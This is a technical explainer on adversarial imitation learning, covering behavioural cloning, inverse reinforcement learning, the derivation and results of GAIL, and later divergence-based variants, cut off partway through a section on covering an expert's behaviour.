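# Adversarial imitation learning: training a policy from demonstrations without a global reward, and how far it scales

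## Learning from demonstrations without being told the reward

Adversarial imitation learning is a family of methods for training a machine to act like an expert from recordings of the expert's behaviour. Two neural networks train together. One chooses the actions. The other, the discriminator, estimates the probability that a piece of behaviour came from the expert rather than the learner. The first network learns to produce behaviour that the discriminator scores as expert, while the discriminator learns to tell the learner's behaviour from the expert's. If training succeeds, the two become indistinguishable. The family goes back to *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016), by Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon, which introduced the algorithm known as GAIL. Researchers have since tried the idea on simulated bodies, video games, robots, driving and language models.

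Adversarial imitation learning is attractive because nobody has to write down a score for good and bad behaviour, or infer from the demonstrations a score that holds everywhere.

### States, actions and rewards

For a robot arm that has to stack three blocks, the *state* at any moment is the angles of its joints, the positions of the blocks, and whether the gripper is open. An *action* is a command, such as to turn a joint or close the gripper. The *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that maps what the arm observes to a probability distribution over actions. Running the policy from start to finish produces a *trajectory*, a sequence of states and actions.

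A *reward* is a number attached to each step that measures how well things are going. In *reinforcement learning*, the arm tries different actions, and the training algorithm shifts the policy toward those that led to a higher total reward, in which later rewards usually count for somewhat less. The steps the arm takes during training, in the world or in a simulator, are its *environment interaction*, and there can be millions of them.

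All this assumes that someone has supplied the reward, which is harder than it sounds. If the arm gets a point only for a finished tower, an untrained arm moving at random will almost never earn it, so it has nothing to learn from. If it gets points for the height of the red block, it may learn to hold the block in the air rather than stack it. In their textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) give this accidental exploitation of the reward as one reason to have an expert demonstrate the task. Another is that free exploration can be expensive or unsafe with a real robot.

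Collecting demonstrations is simple by comparison. A person steers the arm with a joystick while a computer records each state and the action that followed. The expert can also be a scripted controller or an already trained policy (Santana, 2025, *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*), and much of the research relies on such machine experts.

### Copying the actions

The obvious thing to do with such recordings is to treat them as a table of questions and answers. *Behavioural cloning* trains the policy by ordinary supervised learning to output the expert's action given the expert's observation. With $M$ recorded pairs of state $s_i$ and action $a_i$, and a policy $\pi_\theta$ whose adjustable weights are $\theta$, training minimises

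$$-\sum_{i=1}^{M} \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i),$$

which is large when the policy gives low probability to what the expert did. For continuous actions, such as the torque on a joint, the squared distance between the predicted and the recorded action serves the same purpose. The learner never has to move during training.

An early and famous example is ALVINN, a small network that steered a modified Chevy van at Carnegie Mellon University, which Pomerleau described in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*. The network took a 30-by-32-pixel image as input, and its 30 output units represented steering directions from sharp left to sharp right. The van steered toward the center of the peak of activity, which allowed finer corrections than picking the single most active unit. The network trained on a person's steering while they drove for about five minutes at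 roughly 4 miles per hour. Afterwards it could drive the van on similar roads at up to 20 miles per hour, the vehicle's top speed.

Pomerleau also saw that because a competent driver stays in the middle of the road, the recordings contain no examples of getting back to it. The network will drift at some point, and it then receives an image it hasn't been trained to handle. The block-stacking arm has the same problem. If it sets the second block down a centimeter off, which the expert never did, the policy has no example of what to do next, and a bad action leads to a state even less like the demonstrations.

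This is *compounding error*, and the underlying mismatch between the states seen in training and the states met in use is called *covariate shift*. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) traced the problem to supervised learning's assumption that test examples come from the same distribution as training examples. Imitation breaks this assumption because a policy's own actions determine which states it meets next. A policy that errs on 1% of steps completes 100 steps without an error only about 37% of the time. The 1% is its error rate on the expert's states, and the rate can be far higher after a mistake.

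Better networks and more recordings reduce drift but don't eliminate it. Santana lists other sources of drift unrelated to network size: noisy sensors, delays between command and movement, an environment that responds differently to the same action, and experts whose hesitations and overshoots the learner copies.

Pomerleau generated the missing data artificially. His software made 14 shifted and rotated copies of each camera image, as if the van were up to 1.25 meters to one side or pointed up to 6 degrees off, and paired each copy with the steering that would bring the van back. This worked because the geometry of a camera above a flat road is easy to compute, but no comparable method exists for a half-collapsed tower of blocks.

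DAgger (short for dataset aggregation) is a more general remedy. The learner acts, the expert labels each state the learner reached with the correct action, and the policy trains again on all the data collected so far. Santana reports that this led to fewer failed laps than plain cloning in the racing game Super Tux Kart. But DAgger can't be used with only a fixed set of recordings, because it requires an expert who is available throughout training and can name the right action in the situations the learner gets into.

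ALVINN could also learn to steer by the wrong cue. Pomerleau trained a network on a dirt road with a ditch along its right side. The road itself was hard to make out, so the network relied mostly on the position of the ditch. When the van drove the other way, with the ditch on its left, it swerved from side to side. Any network trained to predict or classify can come to rely on a cue like that, including the discriminator in adversarial imitation learning, which is a classifier.

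### Working out the reward

Copying an expert's actions does not capture the reasons for them. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) tries to recover those reasons by inferring a reward function under which the demonstrated behaviour is optimal, or at least likely. Gammelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a robot that must cross a city quickly. A policy that copies the expert learns to turn right at a certain intersection, but has no action to copy at one the expert never visited. IRL might infer that the expert prefers roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, and a planner can apply that preference on any street.

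The difficulty is that behaviour does not pin down the reward. If the reward is zero everywhere, all policies tie for best, so the expert's policy is optimal too, and zero always counts as a solution. Double every reward and the best policy stays the same. A subtler family of lookalikes comes from *reward shaping*. Pick any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number to each state, and replace the reward $r$ for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ by action $a$ with

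$$\hat r(s,a,s') = r(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$, a little below 1, is the discount on later rewards. Whatever bonus the arm collects on entering a state, it pays back on leaving. Over a whole trajectory the extra terms cancel except for one that depends on the starting state, which no action can change. The optimal policy is therefore identical, and the demonstrations cannot reveal which of the two rewards the expert had in mind.

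Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), which set out the first methods, began by characterising all the rewards that fit a given policy. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch stress in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not determine a single reward. Practical methods add a rule for choosing among the rewards that fit. Some choose the reward under which the expert beats the alternatives by the widest margin, and others choose the one that requires assuming the least beyond what the demonstrations show.

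Rewards that lead to the same behaviour can stop doing so when the effects of actions change. In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) point out that a reward learned for state and action can depend on where that action led during training. If the arm is then fitted with a stronger motor, the same command moves the gripper further. The bonuses no longer cancel, and the policy that maximises the learned reward may no longer stack blocks.

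Many IRL algorithms also need extremely large amounts of computation, which Ho and Ermon attribute to running reinforcement learning in an inner loop. Apprenticeship learning, a classical method described by Gammelli and colleagues, shows how this happens. It assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as the height of the tower and the speed of the gripper. With weights $w$, a policy $\pi$ scores $w^\top \mu(\pi)$, where $\mu(\pi)$ is the list of discounted feature totals that it collects on average. The algorithm finds the weights, of length at most 1, under which the expert outscores every policy tried so far by the largest margin. If that margin is tiny, it stops. Otherwise it solves a complete reinforcement learning problem to find the optimal policy for those weights, adds that policy to the list and repeats. If training a block-stacker takes a day and the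 loop needs thirty rounds, learning the reward takes a month.

The same method comes with a guarantee that undercuts the search for the reward. Call the expert's policy $\pi_E$. If the learner's feature totals lie within a distance $\epsilon$ of the expert's, then for every weight vector of length at most 1

$$|w\cdot\mu(\pi) - w\cdot\mu(\pi_E)| \le \epsilon .$$

The true weights are among those vectors, so the learner scores within $\epsilon$ of the expert on the true reward even if the algorithm never found that reward. This guarantee doesn't hold if what the expert cares about isn't in the list of features.

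### Must the reward be right everywhere?

Ho and Ermon asked why a learner should have to learn the expert's reward if the aim is to act like the expert. A reward explains what the expert does but doesn't directly tell the learner how to act, and researchers often judged inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) algorithms by the resulting actions anyway.

There are decent reasons to learn a reward. Gammelli and colleagues note that the expert's best policy may be a poor one for a learner with a different body, and that a learned reward might transfer from one robot to another. Fu and colleagues add that a policy is less portable than a reward, and that someone may want the reward in order to infer an agent's goals. But these are reasons to want a reward for later use, with another robot or in a changed environment, and an arm that will keep stacking the same blocks on the same table doesn't need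 one.

Such an arm needs a way to compare its behaviour with the expert's that doesn't depend on a hand-picked list of features. The tool came from image generation. In *Generative Adversarial Nets*, Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) trained two networks against each other. A generator turns random numbers into an image, such as a picture of a face. A discriminator receives a mixture of real photographs and generated ones and outputs the probability that each is real. Training alternates between improving the discriminator's ability to separate the two sets and changing the generator to make the discriminator err more. Nobody has to define what makes a face look real, because the discriminator finds whatever difference remains. In an idealised version, with no limit on what the two networks can represent, training has a single equilibrium. The generator reproduces the distribution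 of the real data exactly, and the discriminator outputs one half for every image because it cannot tell the two sets apart.

At its core, adversarial imitation learning is a generative adversarial network with a policy in place of the generator and trajectories in place of images. The discriminator's output serves as the reward in an ordinary reinforcement learning step. "Imitation without a reward" is therefore a loose description, because every step of training uses a reward, though one that can be discarded afterwards.

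IRL aims to learn a *global reward*, a fixed function that ranks behaviour correctly everywhere, so that a new agent could train on it from scratch. A *local reward* is informative only near the current policy, and training must refit it as the policy changes. Ho and Ermon described their discriminator as a "local cost function" (a cost is a reward with the sign flipped).

Early in training, the arm knocks blocks over and the expert doesn't, so the discriminator's score favours leaving them upright. A few thousand attempts later, the blocks stay up but the gripper jerks, and the discriminator, refitted on new attempts, now favours smooth motion. Neither the expert's data nor the arm's new data contains toppled blocks, so nothing keeps the discriminator's score for them accurate. At the ideal end point, the discriminator outputs one half for every state and action, so a second arm trained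 on it from scratch would learn nothing. Fu and colleagues observe that this constant output makes the discriminator unsuitable as a reward.

Adversarial imitation learning avoids solving a full reinforcement learning problem for each candidate reward, but it gives up a reusable reward. The learner also has to keep acting throughout training so that the discriminator can compare its current behaviour with the demonstrations. Behavioural cloning needs none of this interaction, which Santana warns can be risky on a physical robot and computationally demanding in a simulator.

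### What "high-dimensional" means

Ho and Ermon presented GAIL as a method for large, high-dimensional environments. Much of the later argument over whether adversarial imitation scales depends on what "scales" means, since the word covers at least three different difficulties.

The experiments used simulated bodies with many joints. A simulated humanoid has to coordinate its whole body at once, but the policy receives a *compact observation* of at most a few hundred numbers, such as joint angles and speeds. Nearly all of these numbers are relevant to the task.

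With a camera, the input dimensions are pixel values. ALVINN's coarse image already had 960 of them, and a 200-by-200 color image has 120,000, most of which describe the table, wall and lighting. The arm may have no more joints than before, but the larger input makes the discriminator less reliable. It can now tell the expert from the learner by a *spurious feature*, a difference between the two datasets that has nothing to do with the task, such as a shadow that appears only in the expert's recordings.

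In language, the problem is large because a text is a long sequence of choices. Each action selects one word, or piece of a word, from a vocabulary of perhaps 50,000, so there are about $10^{470}$ possible texts of 100 choices. A discriminator that scores only the finished text gives a single number for all 100 choices, and the training algorithm has to work out how much each one contributed to it.

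## The 2016 algorithm: derivation, procedure and first results

Ho and Ermon started from inverse reinforcement learning and asked what policy a learner ends up with if it first infers a reward and then trains on it. They found that the same policy solves a different problem, in which no reward appears. They then introduced a discriminator as a practical way to solve this second problem.

### Inverse reinforcement learning with room for chance

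They started from *maximum causal entropy IRL*, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues had developed. If action A leads to more reward than action B in some state, an ordinary optimal policy never takes B. Real experts sometimes do, so a model that allowed only the best action would give most of their recordings a probability of zero. Ziebart's method therefore adds a bonus for randomness to the reward. As Gleave and Toyer (2022) explain in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, this bonus makes it possible to treat an expert's lapses as random mistakes.

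The bonus is the *causal entropy* of the policy,

$$H(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t} -\gamma^t \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\Big],$$

which is zero for a policy that always does the same thing in the same state and largest for one that picks its actions evenly at random. "Causal" means that only the randomness in the learner's own choices counts. The entropy of whole trajectories would also include randomness in the environment, and Gleave and Toyer warn that maximising it favours actions with uncertain and possibly risky outcomes. A block-stacking arm would earn a bonus for tossing a block in the air, because nobody can predict where it will land.

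Suppose a single state has two actions, A and B, that both lead back to it, and an expert chooses A 80% of the time. Without the bonus, this behaviour is optimal only if A and B have the same reward, and then every other mixture is optimal too. With the bonus, the best policy chooses each action with a probability proportional to $e^{\text{reward}}$, so it chooses A 80% of the time if A's reward is $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$ higher than B's.

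To find such a reward in general, the method solves

$$\max_{c}\;\Big(\min_{\pi}\; -H(\pi) + \mathbb{E}_\pi[c(s,a)]\Big) - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[c(s,a)],$$

where $c$ is a cost, $\pi_E$ is the expert's policy, and $\mathbb{E}_\pi[c]$ is the total discounted cost that policy $\pi$ runs up. The inner minimisation is reinforcement learning: it finds the policy with the best combination of low cost and high entropy. The outer maximisation looks for a cost under which the expert does as well as possible against that rival.

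Ho and Ermon let $c$ be any function of state and action, so nobody has to pick features in advance. Such a flexible cost function can overfit by being low at exactly the recorded state-action pairs and high everywhere else. They therefore subtracted a penalty $\psi(c)$, the *regulariser*, which can be any convex function of the cost. They left its form open at first, and most of what follows depends on that choice.

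### From costs to visits

The next step was to describe a policy by where it goes. The *occupancy measure* of a policy is

$$\rho_\pi(s,a) = \pi(a \mid s)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t P(s_t = s \mid \pi),$$

the number of times the policy visits each pair of state and action, with later visits counting for less. If $\gamma$ is 0.99, the entries add up to 100, and the expert with two actions has an occupancy of 80 for A and 20 for B.

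In these terms, the total cost of a policy is a weighted sum, $\sum_{s,a}\rho_\pi(s,a)\,c(s,a)$. Each occupancy measure belongs to only one policy, which can be recovered by dividing $\rho(s,a)$ by the total for state $s$ to get the probability of action $a$ in that state. A table of numbers is a valid occupancy measure only if the visits to each state equal the starts in that state plus the discounted arrivals. These conditions are linear, so a weighted average of two valid occupancy measures is also valid. The set of occupancy measures is therefore convex, and the standard theory of convex optimisation applies.

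With $\rho_E$ for the expert's occupancy measure, both stages of the old procedure now work on a single expression:

$$L(\rho, c) = -H(\rho) - \psi(c) + \sum_{s,a}\big(\rho(s,a) - \rho_E(s,a)\big)\,c(s,a).$$

Inverse reinforcement learning raises it by changing the cost. Reinforcement learning lowers it by changing the policy, and with it $\rho$. The expression is convex in $\rho$ and concave in $c$, so it makes no difference which side moves first. Let the policy move first. For a given $\rho$, the most that the cost can then extract, leaving the entropy aside, is

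$$\psi^*(\rho - \rho_E) = \max_c \;\sum_{s,a}\big(\rho(s,a)-\rho_E(s,a)\big)\,c(s,a) - \psi(c),$$

a quantity known as the *convex conjugate* of $\psi$. The cost has dropped out, and what remains is the central result of the paper:

$$\mathrm{RL}\big(\mathrm{IRL}_\psi(\pi_E)\big) = \arg\min_\pi\; -H(\pi) + \psi^*(\rho_\pi - \rho_E).$$

Inferring a reward and then training on it produces a policy whose visits resemble the expert's and which is otherwise as random as possible. The regulariser determines how resemblance is measured. Someone who wants only the policy can minimise the right-hand side directly, without inferring a reward.

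The proof covers only finite sets of states and actions, but the experiments used continuous ones. One reviewer for NIPS 2016, which accepted the paper, found it unclear whether the theory fully applies to the continuous case. Another asked for the conditions missing from the convex argument.

### Too strict and too loose

If $\psi$ is constant, the cost is unrestricted. Wherever the learner's visits differ from the expert's, some cost can then make the penalty for the difference arbitrarily large, so the only solution is an exact match, $\rho_\pi = \rho_E$. (The published version of Ho and Ermon adds the condition that the expert visits every state-action pair at least occasionally.) The costs act as Lagrange multipliers that penalize each violation of the match, and each round of a classic IRL algorithm adjusts them.

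The expert's occupancy measure $\rho_E$ is unknown, so the learner has to estimate it from a finite set of demonstrations, which in a large space miss almost all state-action pairs. If the arm's demonstrations include elbow angles of 30.1 and 30.3 degrees but not 30.2, the estimated occupancy at 30.2 is zero, and an exact match rules that angle out. Exact matching also imposes one constraint for each state-action pair, which is far too many to handle in a large environment.

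At the opposite extreme, $\psi$ can be zero for a small family of costs, such as weighted sums of hand-picked features, and infinite for all others. The formula then reduces to apprenticeship learning, which depends on having the right features. Apprenticeship learning does work in large environments. Ho and Ermon, with Jayesh Gupta, had already used it to train neural network policies with hundreds of observation dimensions.

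### The penalty that produces a discriminator

The regulariser that Ho and Ermon settled on allows any cost that is negative everywhere and averages a penalty over the expert's own data:

$$\psi_{GA}(c) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}\big[-c - \log(1-e^{c})\big].$$

The penalty is smallest at $c = \log\tfrac12$ and grows without limit as the cost of an expert action approaches zero, the highest cost allowed. It looks arbitrary until one rewrites the cost as $c = \log(1-D)$, where $D$ lies between 0 and 1. Every negative cost has this form. Inserting it into the convex conjugate makes two terms in the expert's cost cancel:

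$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[c] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[c] - \psi_{GA}(c) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\log(1-D(s,a))] + \mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[\log D(s,a)].$$

The right-hand side is the usual score for a classifier that has to tell two sources apart. It is high when $D$ is near 1 on the expert's data and near 0 on the learner's. Maximising over costs has become training a discriminator. (In the 2016 paper $D$ is the probability that a pair came from the learner, so $D$ and $1-D$ change places in its formulas.)

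The best possible discriminator has a simple form, which Finn, Christiano and colleagues (2016), in *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models*, use to link such networks to IRL. It is the expert's share of the total at each point:

$$D^*(s,a) = \frac{\rho_E(s,a)}{\rho_E(s,a)+\rho_\pi(s,a)}.$$

Putting $D^*$ back into the score gives, up to a constant and a scaling factor, the *Jensen-Shannon divergence*. With both occupancy measures rescaled to add up to 1, and $m$ for their average, it is

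$$D_{JS}(\rho_\pi,\rho_E) = \sum_{s,a}\rho_\pi\log\frac{\rho_\pi}{m} + \sum_{s,a}\rho_E\log\frac{\rho_E}{m}.$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence $D_{JS}$ is zero only if the two occupancy measures are equal, and it stays finite even when the learner visits state-action pairs that the expert never did. GAIL minimises $D_{JS}(\rho_\pi,\rho_E) - \lambda H(\pi)$, where $\lambda \ge 0$ sets the weight of the entropy bonus. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026), on imitation among several agents, still describes GAIL this way. Replacing $D_{JS}$ with another divergence gives a different algorithm.

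The divergence doesn't by itself solve the shortage of data. A discriminator that could assign a separate value to every pair would memorise the recordings and reject everything else, including the elbow at 30.2 degrees. In practice the discriminator is a small neural network, which tends to give similar scores to similar inputs, so 30.2 scores about as well as 30.1. How well GAIL generalises from a few demonstrations therefore depends on which inputs the network scores similarly, and the derivation doesn't account for this.

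### The training loop

The algorithm repeats three steps.

1. Run the current policy and record its trajectories. Each round in the experiments collected 5,000 state-action pairs for the simplest tasks and 50,000 for the rest.
2. Adjust the discriminator's weights by one gradient step, to raise $\log D$ on the expert's pairs and $\log(1-D)$ on the learner's new ones.
3. Adjust the policy by one reinforcement learning step, with $-\log(1-D(s,a))$ as the reward.

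For the third step, the algorithm estimates $Q(s,a)$, the discounted total of this reward from the moment the learner takes action $a$ in state $s$. It then moves the policy's weights $\theta$ in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,Q(s,a)\big] + \lambda\nabla_\theta H(\pi_\theta),$$

which makes actions with a high total more likely.

GAIL differs from behavioural cloning in judging an action by its total reward rather than the reward for the single step. If the arm nudges the tower off-center, everything it does afterwards is easy to tell from the expert's behaviour, so the nudge gets a low total. An action that returns the arm to states like those in the demonstrations gets a high total, even if no demonstration contains a recovery, but the arm has to find that action by trial and error.

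The policy step uses *trust region policy optimization* (TRPO), an algorithm by John Schulman and colleagues. It limits how far the new policy can move from the old one, measured by the average change in action probabilities over the states the learner visited. Ho and Ermon wanted the limit because the estimated gradient is noisy.

The alternation is not guaranteed to converge, because the argument for swapping the order of policy and cost relied on convexity, which does not hold for neural networks. One NIPS reviewer complained that the paper glossed over how hard generative adversarial networks are to train, and that an unbounded reward could make the policy's gradient estimates vary wildly.

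### Two actions, worked through

The state with two actions shows what the discriminator's reward does and doesn't measure. The expert still chooses A 80% of the time, and an untrained learner chooses it 50% of the time. Here $\lambda$ is zero, as it was on eight of Ho and Ermon's nine tasks.

The best discriminator gives $D(A) = 0.8/(0.8+0.5) = 0.615$ and $D(B) = 0.2/(0.2+0.5) = 0.286$. The reward $-\log(1-D)$ is then 0.96 for A and 0.34 for B, so the learner should choose A more often, as the expert does.

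If the discriminator is now frozen while the learner trains to the end, the learner overshoots the expert and chooses A every time. A learner that chooses A with probability $p$ earns $0.96p + 0.34(1-p)$ on average, which is highest at $p = 1$. It then earns 0.96 per choice, while the expert's own mixture earns only 0.83 under the same frozen reward. But it imitates the expert less closely than it did before this training, because its Jensen-Shannon divergence from the expert has risen from 0.10 to 0.15.

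Refitting the discriminator as the learner changes gives different rewards:

| Learner chooses A | $D(A)$ | $D(B)$ | Reward for A | Reward for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.615 | 0.286 | 0.96 | 0.34 |
| 80% | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.471 | 0.667 | 0.64 | 1.10 |
| 100% | 0.444 | 1.000 | 0.59 | unlimited |

A learner that has gone past the expert's 80% to 90% now earns more for B and moves back. At 80% the two rewards are equal, so the learner can settle there, but it may not. If it responded fully to each new discriminator, it would jump from 50% to 100%, then to 0%, then back to 100%, and never settle. Short policy steps with frequent refitting of the discriminator prevent this, so the trust region does more than limit the effect of noise.

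The reward of 0.96 reflected the ratio of the expert's probability of choosing A to the learner's at that moment, 0.8 to 0.5, not how good A is. The reward is therefore local. It gives the direction of the next small step from the current policy and is out of date after that step.

Maximum causal entropy IRL, by contrast, gives A a reward 1.39 higher than the other action. Together with the entropy bonus, this reward leads any learner to choose A 80% of the time from any starting point, without refitting. GAIL's last discriminator gives either action a reward of 0.69, so it would not train a new learner that chooses A 10% of the time to choose it more often. Ni, Sikchi and colleagues (2020) call such a reward non-stationary in *f-IRL*.

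### Nine simulated tasks

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine control problems. Three are classic reinforcement learning tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, swinging up a two-link pendulum (acrobot), and getting an underpowered car up a hill. The other six run in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. In Reacher, a jointed arm has to touch a target. In the other five, a simulated body has to move forward: HalfCheetah, the one-legged Hopper, Walker, the four-legged Ant, and Humanoid. All the observations were compact, ranging from 2 numbers for the car to 376 for Humanoid, which also needs 17 numbers for each action.

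Each task has a built-in reward. The researchers used it to train an expert with TRPO and to score the learners, which could not see it during training. Each expert trajectory gave the learners only about 50 state-action pairs. The researchers varied the number of trajectories from 1 to 10 on the three classic tasks, 4 to 18 on Reacher, 4 to 25 on the four smaller locomotion tasks, and 80 to 240 on Humanoid.

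GAIL was compared with three baselines, and all four methods used policy networks with two hidden layers of 100 units. The first baseline was behavioural cloning, trained on 70% of the data until the error on the other 30% stopped falling. The other two were forms of apprenticeship learning. *Feature expectation matching* minimises the overall distance between the learner's and the expert's feature totals, and *game-theoretic apprenticeship learning* minimises the largest gap on any one feature. Both used the same amount of environment interaction as GAIL, while behavioural cloning used none.

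The average scores below, for the smallest and largest sets of demonstrations, come from the paper's appendix:

| Task | Trajectories | Random policy | Cloning | GAIL | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4 | −282 | −494 | 4,516 | 4,463 |
| | 25 | | 3,719 | 4,840 | |
| Hopper | 4 | 14 | 51 | 3,614 | 3,571 |
| | 25 | | 3,384 | 3,561 | |
| Walker | 4 | 1 | 32 | 4,878 | 6,717 |
| | 25 | | 1,599 | 6,832 | |
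| Ant | 4 | −70 | 1,612 | 3,187 | 4,228 |
| | 25 | | 3,236 | 4,133 | |
| Humanoid | 80 | 123 | 1,397 | 10,201 | 9,575 |
| | 240 | | 5,661 | 10,362 | |
| Reacher | 4 | −43.2 | −11.0 | −67.2 | −4.1 |
| | 18 | | −4.8 | −8.3 | |

GAIL's most impressive result was on Humanoid, where it matched the expert with the smallest dataset, about 4,000 state-action pairs. It scored slightly higher than the expert, but the difference is well within the expert's own variation of 1,751 points. On a scale where a random policy scores 0% and the expert 100%, cloning reached 59% with three times as much data. The two apprenticeship methods scored a little over 50%.

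On the other four locomotion tasks, GAIL always reached at least 70% on the same scale. Cloning with four trajectories was hardly better than random on Hopper and Walker, and worse than random on HalfCheetah. The results of the two apprenticeship methods varied widely. Feature expectation matching equalled the expert on Hopper with four trajectories, but on Ant both methods scored thousands of points below a random policy, perhaps because their features left out what matters for walking on four legs.

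On Reacher with four trajectories, GAIL did worse than a random policy, while cloning came close to the expert. Ho and Ermon used the entropy bonus only on this task, where a weight of 0.001 raised GAIL's score from −67.2 to −32.4, still far behind cloning's −11.0. With 11 trajectories the two methods were level. The paper doesn't explain the failure, and a NIPS reviewer objected that it offered a partial fix instead of an analysis. One possible reason is that a reaching arm can't fall over, so small mistakes do little harm and cloning's main weakness hardly shows.

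The methods differed less on the easy tasks than the paper's text suggests. Ho and Ermon wrote that GAIL always beat the other three on the classic problems, but in their appendix both apprenticeship methods also balanced the pole perfectly from one demonstration, and feature expectation matching was slightly ahead on the hill-climbing car at three of the four dataset sizes. Cloning did trail on both tasks. The blogger danieltakeshi (2017), in *OpenAI's Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning Code*, reran the released code on these two tasks and got comparable results, except that GAIL did oddly poorly on the pole with the two larger datasets.

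Chance may have affected some of the scores. Cloning on Walker scored 5,947 with 11 trajectories but only 1,599 with 25, though more data shouldn't lower the score. After a reviewer asked about the effect of random initialisation, the published version of Ho and Ermon reported five to seven runs for each task except Humanoid. There wasn't time to do the same for Humanoid, which had given the most striking result.

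The comparison to cloning has a more serious problem. Li, Xu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Rethinking ValueDice* that the 50 pairs from each trajectory were non-consecutive samples from a longer recording, which left out many of the states the expert passed through. A cloned policy soon reaches one of the missing states and has no example to follow. The gaps matter little to GAIL, which compares the policy's overall pattern of behaviour with the expert's. When Li and colleagues gave cloning a single complete trajectory and a standard guard against overfitting, it nearly matched the expert on MuJoCo movement tasks. The 2016 scores are therefore good evidence that GAIL can learn from sparse fragments of behaviour, but weaker evidence that cloning can't learn to walk.

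### The cost in practice time

GAIL needed few demonstrations but a lot of interaction with the environment. On Humanoid it ran 1,500 rounds of 50,000 steps, or 75 million steps in all, which would take a real robot acting 20 times a second 43 days without a break. The four smaller moving bodies took 25 million steps each, Reacher 10 million, and the classic tasks 1.5 million. Ho and Ermon acknowledged that the amount of interaction was comparable to what TRPO needed to train the experts from the true reward, so the demonstrations replaced the reward function without shortening the learning. One NIPS reviewer called the need for so much interaction the method's major limitation and thought the paper obscured it.

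GAIL needs many interactions with the environment because it has to try actions at random to find out which ones bring its behavior closer to the expert's, whereas DAgger can ask the expert for the right action. GAIL also builds no model of how the environment responds, so it can't practice without acting in it. When *Imitation Learning via Off-Policy Distribution Matching* (2019) compared newer algorithms on demonstrations from the 2016 paper, GAIL made no progress within the number of steps allowed, and behavioral cloning recovered the expert's performance from ten trajectories.

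Ho and Ermon expected GAIL to learn considerably faster if it started from a cloned policy. But *Augmenting GAIL with BC for sample efficient imitation learning* (2020) cites a finding that GAIL worked less well when started this way than when trained from scratch.

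## Later objectives: other divergences, non-adversarial versions and recovered rewards

Soon after GAIL, researchers tried divergences other than Jensen-Shannon. Some redesigned the discriminator so that a useful reward could be recovered from it after training, and others looked for ways to train without a discriminator.

### Three rewards from one discriminator

For each pair of state and action, let $u = \rho_E/\rho_\pi$ be how often the expert visits it relative to the learner, with both occupancy measures rescaled to add up to 1. The best discriminator depends on nothing else, since $D = u/(1+u)$. GAIL's reward is one way of turning $D$ into a training signal, and two others are common:

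| Reward | In terms of $u$ | $u=0.1$ | $u=1$ | $u=10$ | Divergence it reduces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $-\log(1-D)$ | $\log(1+u)$ | 0.10 | 0.69 | 2.40 | Jensen-Shannon |
| $\log D$ | $-\log(1+1/u)$ | −2.40 | −0.69 | −0.10 | $\mathrm{KL}(m\,\Vert\,\rho_E)$ |
| $\log D-\log(1-D)$ | $\log u$ | −2.30 | 0 | 2.30 | $\mathrm{KL}(\rho_\pi\,\Vert\,\rho_E)$ |

Here $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\Vert\,q)=\sum p\log(p/q)$ is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, and $m$ is again the average of the two occupancy measures. We can find which divergence a reward reduces by calculating how the divergence changes when the learner visits one pair slightly more often. For $\mathrm{KL}(\rho_\pi\Vert\rho_E)$ the change is $-\log u$ plus a constant, so a learner that maximises $\log u$ moves in a direction that reduces this divergence.

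All three rewards rise with $u$, but they are steep in different places. In *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019) write GAIL's reward as $\log D$ and observe that it only discourages the learner from visiting a pair more than the expert does. This is true of $\log D$ because it is almost flat once $u$ is large. But the 2016 algorithm used $-\log(1-D)$, which is almost flat when $u$ is small and mostly encourages the learner to visit pairs it visits less often than the expert does.

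The sign of the reward also matters, because an episode that has ended earns nothing more. A reward that is always positive therefore gives the learner an incentive to keep the episode going, whatever the expert did. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2019), in *SQIL*, point out that this is the right incentive in the video games Breakout and Space Invaders, where the object is to stay alive. A reward that is always negative, like $\log D$, favours ending the episode early.

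One formula covers the whole family. Take any convex function $f$ with $f(1)=0$ and define the *f-divergence* $D_f(\rho_E\Vert\rho_\pi)=\sum\rho_\pi\, f(\rho_E/\rho_\pi)$. A convex function is the upper edge of its tangent lines, so $f(u)=\max_T\,[uT-f^*(T)]$, where $f^*$ is the convex conjugate. Substituting this gives

$$\min_\pi\max_T\; \mathbb{E}_{\rho_E}[T(s,a)]-\mathbb{E}_{\rho_\pi}[f^*(T(s,a))].$$

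The function $T$ acts as a discriminator but need not be a probability, and $f^*(T)$ is the learner's reward. With $f(u)=-\log u$, for example, the best $T$ is $-1/u$ and the reward is $\log u - 1$. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) obtains GAIL and several of its successors from this formula by changing $f$.

### Covering the expert's behaviour or settling on part of it

All of these divergences are zero when the learner matches the expert exactly, so the choice between them matters most when the learner can't. Suppose a lamp stands between the block-stacking arm and the tower, and the expert reaches around it on the left half the time and on the right the other half, but the learner's policy is a single bell curve over directions.

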